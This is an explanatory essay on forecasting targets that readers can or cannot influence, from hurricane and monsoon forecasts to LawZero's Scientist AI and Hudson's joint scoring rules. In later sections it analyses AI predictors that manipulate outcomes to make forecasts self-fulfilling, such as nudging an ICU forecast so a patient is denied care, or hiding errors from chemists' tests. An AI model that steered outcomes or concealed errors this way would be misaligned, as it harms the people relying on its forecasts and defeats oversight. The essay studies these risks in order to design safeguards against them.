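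By the same reasoning, a high price can be acceptable if the policy reliably pays in the worst cases. Investors in Jamaica's 2024 bond received 7 percent a year above a base interest rate, more than four times the expected annual loss, which Artemis puts at 1.5 percent. But if the bond pays in full after one of the worst storms, Jamaica receives over 60 times the average annual payout.

### When the wind is enough

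An index is most useful when what it measures largely determines the loss. ICPP's *Re-designing crop insurance*, an Indian policy brief, finds that rainfall and crop losses are more closely related when the rain shortage is extreme. A likely reason is that careful farming can save a crop in a slightly dry year but not in a severe drought.

Forecasts of isolated quantities work best under similar conditions. Wind speed is a better guide to how many roofs a tornado will tear off than to how many people it will injure, because injuries also depend on who takes shelter.

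A forecaster can improve on a forecast of the wind alone by adding other facts that the forecast can't change, such as the age of the houses, the number of residents over eighty and the share who left before the last storm. A weather service can often get these facts from a census, but an insurer may find them too expensive to collect for thousands of small farms.

The remaining uncertainty comes from what people do after they see the forecast. In the earlier example, a hurricane kills 1,000 people if nobody leaves and 100 if most people do. Even with a perfect wind forecast and a complete record of every building, the toll would still be uncertain by 900 deaths.

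How much is lost depends on who uses the forecast. A family deciding whether to evacuate needs to know how deep the water will be in the house if it stays, which it can largely work out from the height of the flood. It doesn't need a forecast of its own decision. An emergency manager has to plan for what other people will do, such as how many residents will refuse to leave and whether those who leave will jam the highway. A forecast of the flood alone omits this, though it may be what the manager most needs to know. Even a perfect forecast of Hurricane Rita's wind would not have predicted the deaths during the evacuation.

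### Turning wind into deaths with a second model

One reply is that a predictor could forecast only the wind, and a separate model that people can inspect could convert the wind into damage or deaths. Weather services that practice impact-based forecasting already make this conversion in some form. So does the Kenyan insurance, which uses a formula to estimate livestock deaths from the color of pasture. Jamaica's grid is an even simpler version, with a pressure threshold for each box.

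Dividing the work has two advantages. A predictor scored only on the wind can't improve its score by exaggerating the deaths. People can also see which step went wrong. After Hurricane Beryl, anyone with the storm's track and the list of thresholds could see why Jamaica got no money, and argue for different thresholds.

But the second model has its own basis risk. Researchers designed the Kenyan formula to keep basis risk low and tested it on separate data before anyone sold a policy, but it still misjudged 12 of the 32 cases. Jensen and colleagues also found a systematic error that an adjustment could reduce, which they could detect only because they had collected the herders' actual losses.

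A model of deaths trained on past hurricanes also reflects how people reacted to the warnings they received, on the roads they had at the time. A model based on Rita would have predicted far worse traffic before Ike than there was. Conditioning the model on evacuation would avoid building in one particular reaction, but someone would then have to predict the evacuation or leave that judgment to the user.

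The second model still forecasts a reflexive target. People can also respond in ways that the index doesn't record. Jensen and colleagues found that herders bought more insurance when satellite readings at the time of sale pointed to a bad season, although those who personally expected poor grazing bought less. The herders couldn't change the pasture, but their purchases could change the insurer's total payout. A public drought forecast might have the same effect.

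Finally, somebody has to keep the second model up to date. The Kenyan insurers revised their formula in 2013. A weather service could correct its model after each hurricane by comparing predicted deaths with actual ones. But its published predictions could have influenced those deaths, so rewarding it for matching them would bring back the incentive to steer the outcome. Never updating the model would avoid this problem, but the model would become less accurate as people built new houses and roads.

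## Keeping AI predictors on isolated targets while staying useful

Some of the most successful AI systems already predict only isolated quantities. Their users can't influence what is being predicted, but they can use the prediction to decide what to do.

### Storms and proteins

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its daily forecasting in 2025, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. The most accurate, from Google DeepMind, learned patterns from past weather, whereas conventional models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. As soon as Melissa became a Category 1 hurricane, the Center forecast that it would reach Category 5. The Center had never forecast a Category 5 so early in a storm's life. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence in that forecast about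 three days before Melissa struck Jamaica.

The model did better still in 2026. Up to September 6, its five-day track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30 percent, and its wind forecasts were about as good as the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, conventional models first forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana for Hurricane Isaias, while DeepMind's forecast one toward the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore near Destin, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the Center had followed the AI model closely from its first advisory on the storm. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as two-day forecasts used to be, according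 to a *Nature* paper cited in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

An extra day of warning gives more people time to leave, so it can change the death toll without changing the storm's path. But people planning an evacuation also need a forecast that doesn't swing from one update to the next. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, had the smallest errors overall but at first jumped back and forth, while the Center's shifted steadily east. Local 10 explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. Scoring a program only on track error doesn't reward steadiness, so people still have to make that trade-off.

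AI predictions of protein structure have even more users. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and scientists struggled for half a century to predict the shape from the chain. DeepMind's AlphaFold now does this well. Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 3 million users of its free database of predicted structures, in over 190 countries. A prediction can save a laboratory months of work determining a protein's structure, and it can't change how the protein folds.

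Drug designers also want to know how tightly a compound will bind to a protein. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, announced a system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how compounds and proteins fit together. The system also estimates binding strength, which helps chemists choose which compounds to put through expensive laboratory tests, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Investors put $5 billion into the company that November, before its first clinical trials, so they evidently expect predictions of isolated quantities to sell.

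### The monsoon and the farmers

In much of India, farmers sow when the monsoon arrives. If they sow after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the crop may fail. They can't change when the rain comes, but if they know roughly when to expect it, they can choose when and how much to sow.

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the monsoon's local arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal et al., 2026) describes the system, which combines two AI weather models with a statistical model of what farmers already know. In one region, for example, past arrival dates alone give a 9 percent chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after June 26. But a farmer who has seen no lasting rain by June 26 can rule out the earlier dates, which raises the chance to 42 percent.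 The team decided that a forecast was worth sending only if it beat this better-informed guess. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the combined system's Brier score was about 15 percent better than that of the guess one week ahead, and still slightly better four weeks ahead.

Aitken and colleagues argue for testing such a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions. A single season's harvest can mislead, because a farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed as a precaution may harvest less in a wet year and still have chosen sensibly. According to India's Press Information Bureau, 31 to 52 percent of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing or land preparation. This is evidence that the forecasts were useful only if the farmers understood them, since a misunderstanding can also change people's plans. The Indian weather service has since launched its own AI forecasts. They cover 3,196 district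 subdivisions up to four weeks ahead, with an error of about four days, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026).

A randomized trial in the Indian state of Telangana shows more clearly what farmers do with a monsoon forecast, though it used an earlier forecast from Germany's Potsdam Institute. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, and J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* gives the main results. The researchers offered the forecast in 100 randomly chosen villages and compared them with 100 villages that received nothing. Another 50 villages were used to test index insurance. Every farmer who got the forecast was told, about 40 days ahead, to expect an average monsoon.

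Farmers who had expected the rain to come earlier than forecast planted 22 percent less land, while those who had expected it later planted 21 percent more. Those who had expected an average monsoon changed nothing. Food consumption per person rose by 7 percent in the villages that received the forecast. Severe floods that year made the effects on profits hard to measure.

The date of the monsoon was isolated, but each farmer's planted area was reflexive. The total planted area may have been much less reflexive. If the two groups that changed their plans had farmed equal areas, their changes would have almost canceled out.

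These systems work both because their targets are isolated and because their developers had decades of weather records and many thousands of laboratory structures to train them on. A predictor might do far worse on an isolated quantity that people have rarely measured, such as the strength of a new alloy.

### Limiting the subject

In 2020, Evan Hubinger's list of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI included "STEM AI", in which developers would train a system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use tools that reveal its internal workings to check that it isn't modeling other subjects. A system that has little information about people should be less able to deceive them.

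Hubinger drew on a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, "Thoughts on Human Models", which called for more research on AI systems that do not model people. One of their reasons was that if a system has learned what people approve of, human approval is no longer an independent test of its work, because the system may have produced the work to win that approval.

Both proposals would make AI predictors less useful, since much valuable work depends on understanding people. They may also be hard to carry out, because scientific data contain traces of the people who chose what to measure. Hubinger expected that a sufficiently powerful STEM system might still develop goals that conflict with human ones. AlphaFold and DeepMind's weather model nearly meet the restriction, but general systems such as Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

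Limiting an AI predictor's subjects is also a poor substitute for limiting its targets. A subject limit would allow forecasts of whether an asteroid will hit a city, an outcome a space agency might be able to change, but exclude estimates of how many people lived in a town last week, which nobody can change.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar limit for public users of a system planned by LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. These users could not ask how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. The limit is mainly meant to prevent misuse. It would also exclude many questions where the forecast could change the outcome, but also harmless ones about people long dead.

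### Limiting what a predictor learns from

LawZero's main safeguard is in the training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and the program returns 5 percent.

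The training data separate measurements and proofs from things people have said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website made the claim. The program, which LawZero calls the Predictor, must estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to teach it about the world without teaching it to imitate the people who write about it.

Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in it may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who has to predict his team's results at the World Cup and can make a predicted defeat come true by playing badly. To remove this incentive, developers score the Predictor only on fixed data that its answers can't alter. They may not reward it for what happens after people read an answer, or even choose between two versions by checking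 which one's published forecasts came true.

The causal graph has no path from an answer through its readers to the score. This protection holds for any question, so people could ask about elections or bank failures as well as storms.

Retraining can bring back some feedback. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later events to the data for a new training run, and earlier answers may have influenced those events. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained program learned to predict deaths that its predecessor had helped to cause, though nobody rewarded either program for causing them. Consequence-invariance removes an incentive to steer events, but it can't prevent this accidental feedback.

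### Forecasts made as if nobody will read them

A predictor trained on outcomes that its answers didn't affect may keep predicting what would happen without those answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke's *counterfactual oracle* is designed to do this, since it receives a reward only when nobody sees its answer. The obvious objection is that people do read forecasts, so forecasts that leave out readers' reactions will be less accurate.

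The loss can be large. In the earlier hurricane example with a slope of −0.9, a predictor that did not account for readers' reactions would forecast 1,000 deaths, and 100 people would die. The forecast would still be correct about how many people would die without a warning, which an official may need to know when deciding whether to issue one. But it would mislead a hospital that used it to plan how many beds it will need.

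Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can still take its readers' reactions into account. People can ask it what would happen if they published each of several numbers, which is the do(F = f) of the causal graph. A separate program, the *Scaffold*, then compares the answers and looks for a number that would come true if published. If there isn't one, it publishes the number that would come closest. For example, if officials evacuate only when the forecast is above 300 deaths, the Scaffold publishes 301, which is wrong by 201.

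One weakness of this arrangement is that the Predictor needs to know how people would react to forecasts it has never made, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. It could learn something from how people have reacted to weather warnings, polls and other forecasts, but people may react differently to a source they trust more.

The other weakness is that somebody has to choose among the forecasts when more than one would come true. In the bank example, these were a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run. Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold pick the safest, here 10 percent, by a written rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores the consequences, such as the least certain forecast. That would presumably be 60 percent, the closest to even odds, and a run would be six times as likely as with the safest forecast. Whoever writes the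 rule therefore helps to decide whether the bank fails. The choice is at least visible, which it wouldn't be if the Predictor made it.

### Withholding an answer

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold has the Predictor estimate how likely some listed harm is if people see the answer and how likely it is if they don't. If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm by more than a set amount, the user gets a symbol that means "no prediction".

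Suppose designers allow a forecast to at most double the odds of harm. A bank has a 1 percent chance of a run if the system publishes nothing and a 5 percent chance if it publishes its forecast. The odds rise from 1 in 99 to 5 in 95, more than a fivefold increase, so the system withholds the forecast. A storm may have a 30 percent chance of killing a hundred people, but if publishing the forecast doesn't raise that chance, the rule allows it.

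This check is close to the test for a reflexive target, since both compare what would happen under different outputs. But the check covers harms on the designers' list, whether or not they are the target. It would catch the false earthquake alarm that emptied the resort's hotels, if the designers had listed such losses. It would also allow a forecast that changed its own target harmlessly.

A refusal can reveal the answer. If the system predicts that sound banks will survive but returns "no prediction" for weak ones, depositors will soon learn to run when they see a refusal. To prevent this, the system has to refuse the question for every bank, which means deciding whether to respond based on the question alone, before looking at the answer.

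### Steering that nobody rewarded

A very capable predictor might work out that some answers are self-fulfilling, even if no such answer appeared in its training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists this among the ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes. A predictor that learned only from historical data may also behave differently once its answers have effects, as Rubi and Johannes also feared. It may search for the answer with the best expected score. Or people may keep the predictors that do best in use and drop the rest, which favors steering even if nobody trains for it.

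Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it, so no forecast can be accurate once the unit acts on it. A predictor that optimizes its expected score will forecast exactly 70 percent, because the patient then gets no extra care and the true chance of death, 90 percent, is fairly close to the forecast. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast that gets the patient extra care.

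Bengio and colleagues answer that training gives the Predictor no reason to search for such forecasts. They add that a harmful plan would take many false answers, all consistent with one another, and that few of the programs training could produce would give them. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous programs among those with about the same training score. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one program in a trillion were dangerous and training made such programs at most a thousand times more common, the chance of training producing a dangerous program would be at most one in a billion.

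Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument for a small R works best if a dangerous program needs a separate lie for each question. But a program could follow one short rule, such as "give the answer that will turn out best", and produce thousands of consistent lies from it. Training might also favor that rule, because on historical data the rule gives the same answers as honesty. Then C could be large. The dispute about Scientist AI largely depends on how often training produces such rules, which is an empirical question.

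LawZero adds another defense by requiring the system to explain its answers in ordinary sentences and training it with a penalty for explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. This should make a plan harder to hide, though Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

The theorem also covers only harms that a single mistaken answer is unlikely to cause. It doesn't cover bank runs, since one honest but mistaken forecast could start one. Even if the predictor is well trained, people still need to screen questions about such harms before asking them.

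Hudson proposes a different defense that lets developers keep learning from real outcomes. Two predictors each forecast the patient's chance of dying with and without extra care, and each one's score is the other's penalty minus its own. For each option, the hospital acts on the more hopeful forecast. If both predictors wrongly forecast a 95 percent chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds it and their scores are tied. But if one forecasts the true chance, the hospital provides the care, and that predictor's penalty is lower by an average of 0.56. Neither predictor gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that lowers both penalties equally. The proof assumes that both predictors have access to the true probabilities, which real ones won't. In simple simulations, training this way still made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that a predictor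 had already learned.

### Who would accept the restriction

People who test AI forecasters mostly ask about human affairs. Researchers launched the benchmark ForecastBench in 2024 with many questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where politics, business and conflict are common subjects. They generated others from five sources of data: share prices, economic statistics, records of armed conflict, facts on Wikipedia such as chess ratings, and temperatures at French weather stations. Only the temperatures are clearly isolated, meaning that a trusted public forecast could not change them. If a test drew equally on the five sources, a strict screen for isolation would reject about four fifths of its questions.

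In the test, however, nearly all of these targets are isolated. Nobody trades on a model's answer if it stays in a researcher's file until the question settles. If the same model later gives the same kind of answer to a million customers, their trades can move the share price, which makes it a reflexive target. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a forecaster would behave when people read its forecasts.

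Most customers who would accept a predictor restricted to isolated targets already use one. The Hurricane Center wants to know where the storm will go, and chemists want to know which molecules will bind. An insurer whose payouts depend on wind speed needs to forecast only the wind. Farmers in Telangana would no doubt also like to know the price of cotton at harvest, but a forecast of when the rain would arrive was enough to change what they planted.

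A political campaign has little use for a predictor that doesn't forecast voters' behavior, and a bank regulator's most urgent questions are about what depositors will do. These customers could go to a competitor whose predictor has no such restrictions. If they chose the competitor with the best record, they would apply the selection pressure that Hudson describes, and a forecaster could gain customers by nudging outcomes toward its own predictions. LawZero's rules can't prevent this because they bind only the developers of one system.

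A restricted predictor could still serve some of those customers if they asked a different question. A ministry that asks whether emissions will fall next year could instead ask for a forecast of emissions under each policy it is considering. Fornasiere and colleagues give several examples of questions for Scientist AI that already have this form, such as whether running a piece of code would create a security risk. The answer may lead someone not to run the code, but it doesn't change what the code would do if run.

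Limiting a forecast to a small private audience can also help isolate its target. If one pension fund reads a forecast of share prices and trades too little to move them, the prices are almost isolated. This stops working once the forecast's seller has many such clients.

### Screening a question

The earlier criteria combine into a procedure that people can apply before they put a question to a predictor:

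1. Write down the target, the record that will settle it and the date.
2. List who will receive the answer, including programs, and ask whether any of them could change the quantity before that date.
3. Ask whether they could change the record, or which cases get recorded at all.
4. If they could, look for a nearby question that closes the route. It might name an earlier date, fix a condition, or ask about the hazard instead of the harm.
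5. If no such question is useful, estimate the steepest slope and decline unless it is very small, such as 0.02 or less for a yes-or-no question.
6. Check what the predictor's training and selection reward, over the whole series of questions.
7. Ask whether a correct answer could do serious harm, and limit who sees it if so.

The predictor itself shouldn't screen the questions, since a system that gains from steering outcomes would also gain from approving questions that let it steer. The table shows how five questions might be screened.

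| Question | How the answer could change the result | What to ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| Where will the storm's center be in 48 hours? | No practical way | The same question |
| How many people will the storm kill? | People evacuate or take shelter | How strong will the wind be, and how deep the water, at each address? |
| Is this program free of a stated bug? | Programmers edit the program | Is this saved copy free of it? |
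| Will the bank survive until Friday? | Depositors withdraw their money | On last night's accounts, could it pay out a fifth of its deposits at once? |
| How strongly does this compound bind to this protein? | It can't change the binding, but it affects which compounds chemists test | The same question, with some tests chosen at random |

The storm's position easily qualifies as an isolated target, though recording it involves some judgment. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that the Center smooths each storm's path afterward, so the recorded position can be 5 to 10 miles from where the storm was at a given moment. That hardly matters for a forecast two days ahead, because the average error is several times larger. For a forecast one hour ahead, a satellite or aircraft position would be a safer record.

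The death toll fails at the second step, and its replacement, the depth of water at an address, is imperfect because emergency flood barriers can change it. The forecaster may have to ask about the height of the sea offshore instead. An official who needs a death toll for planning can combine these forecasts with a separate model, though this introduces some basis risk.

Whether a program has a particular bug is a mathematical question once people specify the exact version and define the bug precisely, but the answer for next month's version depends on what programmers do. For the specified version, the predictor should supply a proof, and a separate machine should check it. If the bug exists, the developers should learn of it first, because an attacker who heard about it could exploit it before they repair it.

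The bank question has a steep slope, and depositors can respond within minutes by phone. The replacement question refers only to accounts that nobody can now change, and it fixes the size of the withdrawal, so no reader can alter the correct answer. But if that answer is no, publishing it could cause the run it describes. The answer should go only to the bank's supervisors, and the predictor should decline to answer the question publicly for any bank.

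How strongly a compound binds to a protein is an isolated target once the question states the temperature and acidity, but the predictor may still be able to influence which of its predictions chemists test. If they test only the compounds with high predictions, a predictor can hide its errors by giving low predictions to every compound it is unsure about, and a good drug may never reach the laboratory. Testing a random sample of the rejected compounds would expose this. Accurate predictions could also be misused. If the protein is one that a nerve agent attacks, a list of the compounds that bind to it most tightly would identify possible weapons.
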